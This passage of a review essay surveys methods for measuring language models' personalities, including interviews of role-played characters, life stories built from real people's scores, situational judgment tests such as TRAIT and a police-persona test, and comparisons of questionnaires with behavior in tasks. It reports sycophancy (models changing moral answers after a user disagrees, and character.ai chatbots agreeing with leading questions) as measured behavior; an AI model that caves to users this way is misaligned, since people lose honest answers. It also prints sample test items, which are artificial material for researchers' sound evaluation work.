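Another model then scores the answer, and Wang and colleagues tried three scoring methods. In plain conversion, the rater decides how strongly Zhong Li agrees with the original item, here a 5, and a formula combines the item scores as in an ordinary questionnaire. Conversion with trait-specific options works the same way, except that the scale runs between descriptions of the trait, such as "introverted" and "extroverted", instead of "disagree" and "agree". In whole-trait rating, the rater reads several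 or all of the answers about openness and gives a single score, such as 3.9, so it can give more weight to the more revealing answers.

To check the raters, the researchers scored samples of 100 cases by hand. A model's score counted as right if it was less than one point from the human score, and as half right if it was exactly one point away. With plain conversion, GPT-4 was right in 57 cases and half right in 28, for an accuracy of 71%. It reached 82% with trait-specific options and 89% with whole-trait rating.

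This criterion favors whole-trait rating. Plain conversion produces whole numbers, so it must match a whole-number human score exactly to be right, while a whole-trait score of 3.9 would count as right even if the human score were 3.0. But correlations with the human scores do not depend on this criterion, and they rise in the same order (.600, .847 and .925). Trait-specific options probably help because many questionnaires include reversed items. For example, an art lover should disagree with "has few artistic interests", and a rater can easily lose track of the double negative. Asking whether the answer sounds open or closed avoids this problem.

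### Comparing the characters with their reputations

The researchers took the characters' reference personalities from the Personality Database, a website where fans vote on what fictional characters are like. A character counted as extraverted if more than 60% of voters called them extraverted and as introverted if fewer than 40% did. The researchers left out traits that fell in between. The next table shows how often each method's classification matched the fans', with GPT-4 as the rater. Random guessing would match half the time.

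| Method | Big Five | 16Personalities |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 63.3% | 65.6% |
| Self-report, with reasoning before each choice | 67.1% | 66.9% |
| Interview, plain conversion | 64.3% | 75.5% |
| Interview, trait-specific options | 72.2% | 80.2% |
| Interview, whole-trait rating | 76.6% | 80.7% |

A mismatch with the votes can mean that the interview measured the character badly or that GPT-3.5 played it badly. But every row uses the same agents, so the differences between rows come from the methods. On the Big Five, letting characters answer freely helped almost not at all by itself, since plain conversion was only one point better than self-report. Most of the improvement came from how the rater scored the answers.

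The self-report baseline was also at a disadvantage because some models playing uncooperative characters refused to fill in a questionnaire, and the researchers recorded each refusal as a neutral answer. Neutral answers pull a score towards the middle, where a small error can put the character on the wrong side of the midpoint.

With GPT-3.5 as the rater, the interviews matched the votes on agreeableness for 94% of the characters, but on extraversion for only 59% and on neuroticism for 57%. The extraversion ratings matched for 19 of 32 characters, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. The interviews did better on the extraversion dimension of 16Personalities (72%), so the low Big Five result may be due more to the questions than to the characters.

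Fan votes are also an imperfect measure of a character's personality. As a second reference, Wang and colleagues had two or three people who knew each character rate it, and collected 93 sets of ratings. Whole-trait rating agreed with these raters 67.5% of the time on the Big Five and 73.6% on 16Personalities, while self-report agreed with them about 60% and 59% of the time. The interviews' lead on the Big Five was about 7 points, down from 13 against the fan votes. The second reference was not fully independent of the first, because the researchers replaced raters whose judgments differed too much from the website's.

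### How much of an interview it is

The questions came from a questionnaire, so the characters were still describing themselves. When Zhong Li says he values art, an observer would still want to see whether he brings it up without being asked. Wang and colleagues tested how much the questions mattered by replacing them. Agreement with the votes on the Big Five fell from 76.6% to 65.0% with questions from other psychological questionnaires, and to 59.9% with ordinary requests such as "Generate a disclaimer with ten words". The characters' personalities thus showed mainly when someone asked about them, which most requests to a chatbot don't do.

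Leading questions cause a further problem. The researchers also interviewed versions of the same characters on character.ai, a commercial role-playing service, and found that these tended to agree with whatever they were asked. When asked if he tended to worry that things would take a turn for the worse, the character.ai version of Zhong Li said he often did. The GPT-3.5 version replied that worrying solves nothing and that it is better to think calmly. A rater who takes the character.ai answer at face value will score the chatbot as neurotic when it was only agreeing with the question. The character.ai versions matched the votes on the Big Five only 52% of the time.

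Each question also began a new conversation, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. This makes the scores easier to interpret but rules out follow-up questions. Wang and colleagues argue for interviews partly because an interviewer can draw people out and clear up ambiguities, yet their interviewer never responds to an answer. If a character claims to love parties in one answer and to avoid them in another, the interviewer does not ask about the contradiction.

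Seven of the 60 questions in 16Personalities mention things like movies, phones or deadlines, which some characters, such as a student at Hogwarts, might not know about. GPT-4 adapted the questions where it seemed necessary, for example by changing "books and movies" to "tales and legends". Agreement rose only from 80.7% to 81.8%.

### Taking away the characters' names

GPT-3.5 matched the votes on the Big Five equally often when given only a description of the character or only samples of dialogue (71.3% each), and hardly more often when given both (72.0%). Either source may contain enough information, or the name alone may account for much of the agreement, since GPT-3.5's training data probably included a great deal about characters such as Hermione Granger. The researchers hid the names from the rating model, but a model trained on text about *Genshin Impact* could still recognize Zhong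 Li when he mentions his homeland, Liyue.

Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, tested how a model plays a character without being given the character's name. They replaced the name with "anonymous character" throughout the prompt, then restored it before scoring the responses. On a Chinese test with 77 characters, a trained scoring model rated how faithful each response was to the character on a scale from 1 to 5.

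| Model playing the characters | With names | Without names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 |
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 |

Only GPT-4o's decline was statistically significant. Its score fell most, from 2.839 to 2.607, on how well the character's behavior fit the persona. In a second test, GPT-4o mini compared pairs of responses and more often chose the ones written with names. Peng and Chen conclude that earlier results may have benefited from information about famous characters that the models had memorized.

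Memory may still matter a lot despite the small drops, because a famous character is usually recognizable without a name. Peng and Chen left the names of other characters in place. In their published example, an anonymous Draco Malfoy sneers at Potter and Longbottom and mentions Gryffindor. Peng and Chen acknowledge that models can use such clues. They measured role-playing quality and did not repeat the trait interviews, so nobody knows how far the 80.7% would fall for characters that the model did not recognize.

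They did use interviews as one of three sources for the four-letter personality types they gave the anonymous characters. The other two were the characters' self-reports and fans' votes. For GPT-4o, fidelity rose from 2.801 to 2.975 with self-reported types, 2.960 with interview types and 2.875 with fans' votes. If interviews reveal a character's personality much better than self-reports do, the interview types should have helped more. But this test is indirect, because a type can make a performance livelier without being correct. The fans' votes helped GPT-4o least, even though they served as the correct answers in the original interviews.

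Invented characters avoid the problem of memory. In *Crafting Customisable Characters with LLMs*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 create 68 characters from lists of careers, aspirations, traits and skills based on the game *The Sims*. One is an outgoing, materialistic astronaut who paints. GPT-4 also wrote 50 interview questions for each character. People and a model judge then rated how well several models played the characters, on scales from 1 to 7. For personality, people gave GPT-4 an average of 5.53 and gave 6.19 to a small Llama model trained on these characters' dialogues. These ratings show how convincing a performance is, but they don't measure how extraverted the astronaut seems, so researchers can't use them to compare the trait a model displays with the one it was assigned.

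### Asking a model about its own writing

Interviews can also be about the model itself. In *LMLPA* (2024), Zheng, Wang and colleagues rewrote the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory to ask about language, since a model doesn't go to parties or do chores. For example, "has few artistic interests" became a question about how limited the model's answers on art and other creative subjects are in range or depth. An item about being depressed became a question about generating text that expresses sadness, hopelessness or low energy. Five people with experience in psychology reviewed the questions. The model had to answer each question in one sentence containing "always", "often", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never", and a model rater converted the sentence to a score from 1 to 5.

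A GPT-4-Turbo rater scored 44 answers by GPT-4-Turbo, and its scores correlated between .83 and .88 with those of three human raters. Raters usually agree much less about personality, but this task was also much easier, because a phrase like "I often" or "I never" nearly determines the score.

Zheng and colleagues mainly wanted to stop the order of the answer options from affecting the results. They measured consistency with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance. When they reversed the scale on the ordinary questionnaire, kappa between GPT-4-Turbo's original and new answers was only .401. When they reversed the scale used by the rater in the new system, kappa between the scores was .877. These figures are not quite comparable, because the first reversal affected the model answering the questions and the second affected the model scoring the answers.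 For a closer comparison, the researchers also reversed the list of frequency words shown to the model answering, and eight of its 44 word choices changed. One change made no difference to the meaning, and after the researchers corrected for it, kappa was .730. Open questions therefore made the answers more stable, though by less than the main comparison suggests.

Zheng and colleagues collected answers from GPT-4-Turbo under 250 personas to see whether the five traits stayed distinct. The items formed four groups instead of five. Agreeableness and extraversion each had a group. The conscientiousness items mostly fell into the other two, one dominated by openness and the other by neuroticism. The researchers suggest that some traits look alike when language is the only evidence.

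They also assigned three models one trait at a time and checked whether the scores matched. Scores generally rose with the assigned level but stayed short of the undesirable extremes. Models told to be as disagreeable as possible mostly scored 2 or 3 on agreeableness, and Llama 3 8B's neuroticism score fell to about 2 when its assigned level was 5.

The new questions improve on asking a model how moody it is because researchers can check the answers. In one answer, GPT-4-Turbo wrote that it often shows a limited range on artistic topics because it feels "more comfortable" with what it knows. Researchers could compare that claim with its poems and stories. The human raters scored only the sentence, so their agreement with the model rater shows that both understood the claim in the same way, but not that the claim is correct.

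### Life stories built from real people's scores

Newer models can sustain much longer interviews. Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, started from the questionnaires of 290 real people instead of from fictional characters. The participants had completed a 60-item test of the HEXACO traits, a six-trait model of personality that adds honesty-humility to traits similar to the Big Five. Their scores then passed through three models:

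1. Claude Opus 4.6 received a participant's answers to all 60 items, scores on nine further scales, some biographical facts and a short description of the person's appearance. It turned these into a prompt of about 1,000 words beginning "You are someone who...".
2. GPT-4.1 played the person in a 24-turn interview adapted from the psychologist Dan McAdams's Life Story Interview, which asks about life chapters, key scenes, challenges, values and plans. The result was a life story of about 8,000 words.
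3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the story and estimated the person's answers to the 60 items.

The estimated trait scores correlated .750 on average with the participants' own scores, from .682 for conscientiousness to .825 for extraversion. The result held across different pairs of models. Ten models wrote stories and three scored them, and the average correlation for each writer was between .64 and .74. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best scorer but ranked second to last as a writer, so a model that recognizes personality well in text may not portray it well.

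Wigler and colleagues compare .750 with the reliability of a longer HEXACO test. People who took that test twice, 13 days apart, had scores that correlated about .89, and the researchers describe their result as 85% of this human ceiling. But .89 reflects how much people's answers change between two occasions, and this study used answers from only one. Claude Opus 4.6 had the exact answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 later tried to recover, so a prompt that listed them could have produced a correlation of 1.

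A better comparison is with the 1,000-word prompts themselves. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them directly, its scores correlated at .882 with the participants' scores. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two sets of scores have in common, which was about 78% for the prompts and 56% for the stories. Turning the participants' scores into prompts lost some information, and turning the prompts into life stories lost further information.

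The researchers then checked whether the stories expressed personality or just repeated biographical details. Gemini 3 Flash removed those details from the prompts, and models then tried to match each story to the right prompt among five. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 79.4% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 79.0%, compared with 20% for guessing. Gemini 3 Flash reached 95.2%, but it had edited the prompts itself, which probably gave it an advantage.

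This rules out names and jobs as the main explanation, but not borrowed wording. The edited prompts still contained the descriptions GPT-4.1 had read before writing, including concrete examples of behavior, so a matching model could look for the same phrases or incidents in the story. Wigler and colleagues searched the stories for copied text and found no sentence that closely matched a questionnaire item. But Claude Opus 4.6 had already paraphrased the items, so a search for phrases copied from the prompts would have been more informative.

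The researchers also had three models tell a life story without assigning them a personality. On the questionnaire, Gemini 3 Flash rated itself 5.0 out of 5 for honesty-humility and 1.3 for emotionality, a trait that includes fearfulness and sentimentality. Its life story scored 4.8 and 2.8. The human averages were 3.43 and 3.29, so the story's scores were closer to them than the self-ratings were, especially on emotionality. The story is weak evidence about the model's default character, though, because a model has no childhood to describe and has to invent a narrator, who needs some troubles to make a good life story.

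### Why people's own words are harder to score

The correlation of .750 is far above what researchers usually get with text from people. Wigler and colleagues list earlier results of .37 for answers to interview questions, about .40 for spoken life stories, and .42 for the streams of thought that Wright and colleagues had models score. The highest was .53, for a model specially trained on open-ended answers.

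But the two kinds of study measure different things. GPT-4.1 was told to play a personality described in detail, so that personality shaped the whole story. People talking about their lives have no such instructions, and what they say also depends on what happened to them, what they remember, how well they tell a story and what they want the listener to think. Their questionnaire answers are only loosely related to these things. The life-story experiment shows that one model can infer the personality another was instructed to play from a long text it wrote, but not that models can infer a real person's personality from their words as accurately.

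The scorers' lack of special training supports this reading. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2026) report in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* that models without training for the task performed worst of all the methods they compared on answers written by people. The models that scored the life stories had no such training either but still reached .750, so the stories must have been much easier to score than people's answers. Only models read the stories, so the shared conventions that may have helped GPT-4o's observers could have helped here too.

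Wigler and colleagues could compare the stories with real behavior because 248 of the participants had also taken part in at least three recorded conversations of about three minutes each. Other models rated ten features, such as warmth, vulnerability and humor, in both the stories and the conversations. The correlations were weak, ranging from .08 for humor to .27 for vulnerability. The researchers count nine of the ten as significant, but only five meet the strict threshold they set for testing ten features at once. The study's design may partly explain even these five, since the biographical facts in the prompts came from transcripts of the participants' conversations. For example, a person who mentioned a painful divorce could sound vulnerable in the recording, and GPT-4.1 could then build a vulnerable life story around the same fact.

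## Choosing what to do in described situations

In a situational judgment test, the respondent reads a description of a scene and chooses one of several plausible responses. A scoring key links each response to a level of a trait. Interviews and life stories, by contrast, let a model describe a character in its own words.

### How a choice becomes a score

In *Automatic item generation for personality situational judgment tests with large language models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reprint an item from a German test of self-consciousness, one part of neuroticism. In the item, you are giving a presentation when two colleagues start laughing and whispering. Answering that you would check your clothes or lose your train of thought scores one point, while answering that you would carry on or ask the two whether anything was unclear scores zero.

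In an invented item that measures conscientiousness in a model, a user has ten minutes before a meeting and asks for a one-page summary of 40 pages of notes. Two of the pages give different sales figures for March.

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Trace both figures to their sources before finishing, even if this takes most of the ten minutes | 1 |
| Finish the summary and add a list of every figure the notes contradict | 1 |
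| Use the more recent figure and deliver the summary at once | 0 |
| Leave out the sales figures and deliver the summary at once | 0 |

A model that uses the more recent figure scores 0 on this item. A model that chooses the conscientious response in 14 of 20 such scenarios scores 14 ÷ 20 = .70. A matching questionnaire statement would be "I pay attention to details", and any respondent can see which answer sounds better. In the scenario, being careful has a drawback, because the user may have to go into the meeting without a summary.

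Psychologists give people scenario tests partly for this reason. Li and colleagues cite research in which faking and socially desirable answering affected these tests less than agree-or-disagree questionnaires. Employers also use them to select staff, and *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that scores predict performance at work. Scores also agree fairly well with self-reports. In one comparison Li and colleagues describe, a scenario test of gregariousness written by experts correlated .69 with self-reports, and one written by GPT-3.5 correlated .64. These correlations are higher than those between self-ratings and observers' ratings, but the same person answers both tests, and people taking a scenario test are still predicting their own behavior.

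### Police officers with assigned personas

Yost and colleagues built a situational judgment test for models playing police officers. Psychologists wrote 20 scenarios, each with six possible responses, one for each HEXACO trait: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. In one scenario, an officer answers an alarm at a closed store, finds a door pried open and must decide whether to wait for backup. GPT-4.1 varied features such as the urgency, the danger and the people involved to produce 4,000 scenarios for about $150.

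Some of the new responses fitted more than one trait, which the researchers call trait bleed. A model scored each response from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted its intended trait, and rewrote those that scored below 5. A psychologist and a patrol officer then rated 30 scenarios. They gave the responses at least 4.87 out of 5 for fit, but gave the scenarios only 3.83 for realism, compared with 5 from GPT-4o mini. Both experts belonged to the research team, so nobody independent has checked the test.

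GPT-4.1 also wrote the personas. For each officer, it was given personal details based on US census data, a summary of a police memoir and one of eight types, such as the "Tough Cop" or the "Lazy Officer". It then wrote a scene from the officer's life, followed by a matching psychological profile. The prompts did not set HEXACO levels, so the researchers had no target scores. They compared the choices with each officer's type and with the model's answers to a HEXACO questionnaire while playing the same officer.

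Two officers illustrate the results. Hung Wong is a "Tough Cop" who values hierarchy and procedure. Eleanor Hagedorn is a "Nice Cop" who tells stories and prefers to mediate. The table gives their questionnaire scores, in standard deviations above or below average, and the share of scenarios in which they chose each trait's response.

| Trait | Wong, questionnaire | Wong, choices | Hagedorn, questionnaire | Hagedorn, choices |
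|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | +3.84 | 38.3% | +3.03 | 30.0% |
| Emotionality | −0.59 | 3.3% | +1.09 | 5.0% |
| Extraversion | −1.37 | 5.0% | +1.13 | 11.7% |
| Agreeableness | −0.78 | 6.7% | +1.38 | 26.7% |
| Conscientiousness | +5.38 | 40.0% | +2.38 | 8.3% |
| Openness | 0.00 | 6.7% | +1.88 | 18.3% |

After reading the written profiles, an expert predicted that conscientiousness and honesty-humility would dominate Wong's choices, and that honesty-humility, agreeableness and openness would dominate Hagedorn's. Both officers chose as predicted. Wong's choices also fit the questionnaire well, but Hagedorn rarely chose the conscientious response, even though conscientiousness was her second-highest questionnaire score. Yost and colleagues suggest that when several traits are high, scenarios bring out those that most strongly direct a decision. That could be true, but it could explain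 almost any mismatch. A simpler explanation is that each officer's six percentages must add up to 100, so Hagedorn, who is above average on every trait in the questionnaire, cannot be high on all of them in the scenarios.

Choices matched questionnaire scores much less closely in a larger group. When Qwen2.5-7B played 1,504 officers in 500 scenarios, the correlation between the two was .50 for extraversion, between .22 and .34 for four other traits, and −.12 for honesty-humility. The researchers report that all six questionnaire scores together explain 86 to 99% of the variation in choices. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the correlations and may come from a regression without a constant term, which can inflate them.

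The results for the officer types reveal a problem with the responses themselves. Nice Cops chose more agreeable responses than the model did without a persona, as expected. But Lazy Officers had the highest standardized conscientiousness score of all eight types, 2.13 standard deviations above the model without a persona. The store scenario suggests why. The honest, anxious and conscientious officers all wait outside for backup, and the responses differ mainly in the reasons they give. A lazy officer would probably wait outside too, but none of the responses gives laziness as the reason. In another scenario, the conscientious response includes the sentence "You take pride in being organized and reliable", which reads like a questionnaire item. Rewriting responses to fit one trait more clearly may have made this problem worse.

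Some choices may also reflect stereotypes. GPT-4.1 chose conscientious responses about 52% of the time for East Asian, Southeast Asian, Colombian and Hispanic or Latino officers, more than twice the average of 24%. Wong is East Asian, so both his ethnicity and his type may have contributed to his score.

Yost and colleagues estimate that the scenario explains 39% of the variation in choices and the persona only 4%. They seem to have numbered the traits from 0 to 5 in alphabetical order and treated the numbers as quantities, since this would give a total variance of about 2.37 and they report 2.40. A difference between agreeableness (0) and openness (5) then counts 25 times as much as one between agreeableness and conscientiousness (1), so the percentages are only a rough guide. Even with a 4% share, a long test could separate personas reliably. Every persona faces the same scenarios, so the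 variation due to scenarios can be left out. A single choice would then have a reliability of only about .06, but by the Spearman-Brown formula 150 choices would reach .91.

### Eight thousand everyday scenarios

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) used the format mainly to compare models' default personalities in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* Their test, TRAIT, covers the Big Five and the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. GPT-4 expanded 71 items from two published questionnaires into 1,600 more specific descriptions. One description based on "I'm outgoing and sociable" was a preference for sociable hobbies over solitary ones. For each description, the researchers drew 20 situations at random from a database of everyday events, and GPT-4 picked the five most relevant and turned them into scenarios. In one, somebody who walks to clear their mind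 finds that inviting friends makes the walk less peaceful, and asks what to do.

Each of the 8,000 scenarios has two responses that indicate a high level of one trait and two that indicate a low level. A model's score is the percentage of scenarios in which it chooses a high response. Unlike in the police test, a high score on one trait does not force lower scores on the others. Two psychology professionals classified the responses to 200 scenarios as high or low, and their answers matched the key 97.5% of the time.

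The researchers gave TRAIT and the original questionnaires to eight models, GPT-3.5 and seven small open ones. The next table shows how often the models refused to answer and how often their answers changed when the researchers altered the test without changing its meaning.

| Percentage of items | Big Five questionnaire | TRAIT, Big Five | Dark Triad questionnaire | TRAIT, Dark Triad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
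| Refused, open answer | 53.9 | 3.1 | 45.7 | 3.3 |
| Refused, multiple choice | 30.8 | 0.0 | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| Changed with the instructions | 37.2 | 31.6 | 54.7 | 28.1 |
| Changed with the order of options | 62.0 | 33.5 | 66.5 | 28.2 |
| Changed with a paraphrase | 22.9 | 24.5 | 27.3 | 16.8 |

The drop in refusals is the clearest advantage, at least for models of that period. Reliability improved less consistently. On the Big Five, paraphrasing changed slightly more answers in TRAIT than in the questionnaire. Reordering the options still changed about a third of the answers from high to low or the reverse, while a model choosing between high and low at random would change half. Lee and colleagues reduced this effect by averaging each model's results over two option orders.

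GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet scored 86 and 87 out of 100 for agreeableness and no more than 11 on any Dark Triad trait. The researchers also compared five models trained to follow instructions and behave acceptably with four trained only to continue text.

| Trait | With further training | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 78.3 | 66.7 |
| Conscientiousness | 91.0 | 81.7 |
| Openness | 56.3 | 67.8 |
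| Extraversion | 32.8 | 46.9 |
| Dark Triad, average | 9.3 | 27.0 |

These groups contain different models, so training may not explain every difference between them. A comparison within one model family gives more convincing evidence of training's effect. Training Llama 2 7B on examples of instructions and good answers raised its agreeableness by 22.9 points and lowered its extraversion by the same amount. Further training to prefer some answers over others changed no trait by more than 2.7 points.

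Choices also varied widely between scenarios based on the same description. For extraversion, the five choices were all high or all low for only 13.9% of the descriptions, and split three to two for 53.1%. Coin flips would give 6.3% and 62.5%. Choices were much more consistent for narcissism, with all five the same for 61.2% of the descriptions. Lee and colleagues point out that people's behavior also varies with the situation. Researchers still use TRAIT, and *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) describes it as a measure of "stable behavioral tendencies". For extraversion, at least, these tendencies are stable only when averaged over many scenarios.

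TRAIT's questions also ask for advice. In an item printed in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), someone asks how to approach Giana and restart a conversation. Suggesting a big smile and a high five counts as extraverted, while a calm approach and a gentle question count as introverted. Chatbots do give advice, so the item is more realistic than asking whether a model enjoys parties. But a very sociable adviser might recommend the gentle approach because it suits Giana.

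### What models claim and what they choose

If scenarios and questionnaires measure the same tendencies, a model's choices should match its description of itself. *Is Self-Knowledge and Action Consistent or Not* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing several models' answers to personality questionnaires with their tendencies in realistic scenarios, using people's response patterns as a reference. It found substantial disparities between the two measures, which it calls "self-knowledge" and "action", although the second is only a stated choice.

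*ActTraitBench* (2026) compared self-reports and decisions in 14 newer models and again found substantial gaps, which grew with size among the larger Qwen3 models. When assigned personas, 12 of the 14 models strayed further from the assigned trait in their decisions than in their self-reports. The average gap narrowed by 21% when models had to identify their personality, interpret the situation and plan an action before deciding. Part of the gap therefore seems to come from models failing to apply a persona they can describe. Contreras tested 25 models in their default characters and found that their rankings on scenario items were unrelated to their rankings on direct items.

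*More Than Just Style* (2026) compared ordinary models with models given a personality by training, by a prompt or by both. The assigned personalities changed the models' judgments and decisions in matched scenarios, but their basic abilities stayed broadly the same, so a change in choices need not mean that the persona has made the model less capable.

None of these disagreements between questionnaires and scenarios shows which of the two is closer to behavior.

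### Whether scenarios come closer to behavior

Scenarios should work better than questionnaire statements such as "I am outgoing" because they give a model something specific to respond to. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) also argue in *UPLex* that scenarios get around chatbots' trained reluctance to answer direct questions about their personality. The low refusal rates on TRAIT support this argument. But a model may respond to a scenario as a character it has adopted for the scene.

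In a more direct test, Yost and colleagues had models playing police officers take EmoBench, a test of emotional intelligence, and TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Agreeable choices in the scenarios correlated .70 with EmoBench scores, compared with .51 for agreeableness in the questionnaire. This is some evidence that the scenarios are more useful, but models also choose answers to described situations in EmoBench, so the shared format may explain part of the difference. Models that chose more honest responses in the scenarios did worse on TruthfulQA (−.44). A model can be honest and still mistaken, but this correlation does not support the honesty scale.

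The main difficulty is that trained assistants may all favor the same response. Yost and colleagues cite studies in which models matched or outscored people on established situational judgment tests, which shows that models often know what a sensible person should do. In the police scenarios, the model without a persona chose the conscientious response 58% of the time and the honest one 32%, leaving 10% for the other four traits. The statistical model the researchers fitted to the choices shows how this can hide a trait. In simplified form, it gives each response an appeal:

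appeal = general popularity + (sharpness of the scenario × persona's level of the trait)

The probability of choosing a response is *e*^appeal divided by the sum of *e*^appeal over all six responses. Suppose the conscientious response has a popularity of 3 and the others 0, and the scenario has a sharpness of 1.6, about the average in the police test. A persona that is average on every trait chooses the agreeable response 4% of the time. One that is a standard deviation more agreeable chooses it 17% of the time, but still chooses the conscientious response 69% of the time. Two default characters usually differ by less than that, so a scenario with an obvious best answer would hardly separate them. The invented item about sales figures probably has this fault, because almost any well-trained assistant would finish the summary and list the contradictions.

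Test writers can look for scenarios in which good assistants disagree, but they often have a model write them. GPT-4 wrote TRAIT's scenarios and responses, and GPT-4.1 wrote both the officers and most of their dilemmas, then made the officers' choices in some of the analyses. If GPT-4.1 associates methodical people with paperwork, it can write a methodical officer, offer a response about paperwork and choose it, and the test will appear to work. Writing TRAIT does not seem to have given GPT-4 an unusual score, since Claude Sonnet's agreeableness score was almost identical, but the two models may share many assumptions. Lee and colleagues warn that GPT-4 tends to reflect the views of richer countries, and the professionals who checked TRAIT's answer key judged only whether each response was high or low on the trait.

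Supplying the responses also hides what a model would have done unprompted. A model that would not have noticed the conflicting sales figures can still choose to check them once the item mentions them. *UPLex* avoided part of this problem by letting models answer in their own words and having another model score the answers, though the scenario still included the detail that needed attention. The model can also choose to check the figures without delaying anyone, since no user is waiting for the summary. For this reason, some researchers, as in *The Personality Illusion*, have compared self-reports with tasks in which the model has to act.

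## Questionnaires compared with behavior in set tasks

In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues compared 12 models' questionnaire answers with their behavior in four tasks based on psychology experiments. The models answered a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. They did the tasks in separate conversations. Six of the models were small, such as Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The other six were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Newer models have since overtaken these six.

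### Pairing traits with behavior

The four tasks produced five scores. The researchers used studies of people to work out whether each score should rise or fall with each trait. The table omits two of the 30 score-trait pairs because the researchers considered their expected direction unclear.

| What the model does | Score | Should rise with | Should fall with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, knowing that a bad card costs points and ends the game | Number of cards | Extraversion, openness | Conscientiousness, agreeableness, self-regulation |
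| Assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two groups, such as Black and White | Stereotyping | Extraversion, neuroticism | Openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness, self-regulation |
| Answers factual questions and states its confidence from 0 to 10 | Overconfidence | Extraversion, neuroticism | Openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness, self-regulation |
| Sees its answers again and restates its confidence | Inconsistency | Neuroticism | All the others |
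| Answers moral dilemmas, then answers again after a user takes the opposite side | Share of answers changed (sycophancy) | Extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism, self-regulation | Openness |

Some of these pairings are debatable. One source the researchers cite for the link between agreeableness and sycophancy is a study of how well agreeable people understand other minds, which is different from giving in to other people. The word-sorting task is based on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words because this makes a bias harder to hide. The models' version records only where each word goes, so it measures an explicit choice.

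Each model completed the questionnaires and tasks 27 times, with three short system prompts (standing instructions such as "You are a helpful assistant"), three levels of randomness and three repeats of each combination. The researchers then tested whether each model's task scores rose or fell with its trait scores as they would in people.

About 24% of the associations were statistically significant, nearly five times what chance should produce. But only 52% of the significant ones ran in the same direction as in humans. The percentages for individual traits imply about 44 out of 84, and chance would produce at least that many matches more than a third of the time. For example, higher self-rated agreeableness went with more sycophancy among the large models, as expected, but with less among the small ones. Counting all associations, significant or not, Qwen3 235B matched the human direction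 82% of the time and was the only model clearly above chance.

The researchers also assigned personas, using three ways of turning trait words into a prompt. They then tested how well a model's scores predicted whether it had been given a persona. In the result they highlight for the agreeable persona, the coefficient was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy. The coefficients are in log odds, so one standard deviation more self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the persona by *e*^3.95, or about 52, while one standard deviation more sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03. The sycophancy coefficient varied with the wording of the prompt but was at most 0.32. A persona high in self-regulation likewise raised self-reported self-regulation without reliably changing how many cards the models turned over.

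### Weak links in people, unstable scores in models

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, raises two objections to this design. The first is that broad traits predict single acts weakly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed .20, so an extravert may still be cautious at cards. The second is that the questionnaires and tasks ran in separate conversations, so a model had no access to its questionnaire answers during the tasks.

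The first objection explains why few associations were significant, but not why their directions were close to random. If every true correlation had been between .10 and .20 in the human direction, 27 runs would have shown the right direction about 69 to 84% of the time, but the average across the six traits was about 54%.

A more serious problem is that the 27 runs mostly compared a model with itself under slightly different settings, whereas research on people compares different people. Kocielnik and colleagues later checked whether the same settings gave the same Big Five scores in another conversation. The correlations were between .01 and .10, so the small differences between runs were almost entirely noise, and behavior could hardly have correlated with them. The researchers defend the questionnaire because its items agreed well with each other when models had personas. But items can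 agree within one conversation even if the score changes in the next.

The sequel also compared the averages of different models, which is closer to the question people usually ask about default characters. It tested eight pairings of a trait with a task, but on only 11 models. Two results were significant. More neurotic models took fewer risks, as expected, and more open models stereotyped more, the opposite of what research on people suggests.

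### Asking about the behavior itself

Psychologists who want to predict a particular act usually ask about that act. In Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behavior, an act depends most directly on the intention to do it. The intention depends on the person's attitude toward the act, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have over it. In people, intentions measured this way correlate about .47 with behavior.

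Kocielnik and colleagues wrote questions of this kind for the same four tasks. Each task had two strategies, and each questionnaire covered one of them. Before the card game, for example, a model rated how far it intended to follow either a cautious strategy or a gain-seeking one over the next 20 rounds. The researchers then scored how well the model's behavior fitted the strategy it had been asked about. The 11 models included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, as well as four from the first experiment.

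The table gives average correlations within models. For the Big Five, it shows the better result from two relevant traits, and a positive number means the correlation runs in the same direction as in humans.

| Task | Big Five, same conversation | Specific questions, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .07 | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .06 | .47 | −.07 |
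| Card game | .06 | .22 | .12 |
| Word sorting (implicit bias) | −.03 | −.59 | −.66 |

In the first three tasks, which depend on deliberate choices, the model's answers to the specific questions correlated with its behavior at about .40 on average when it answered them in the same conversation as the task. That is within the range for people. Big Five scores predicted almost none of the behavior in these tasks.

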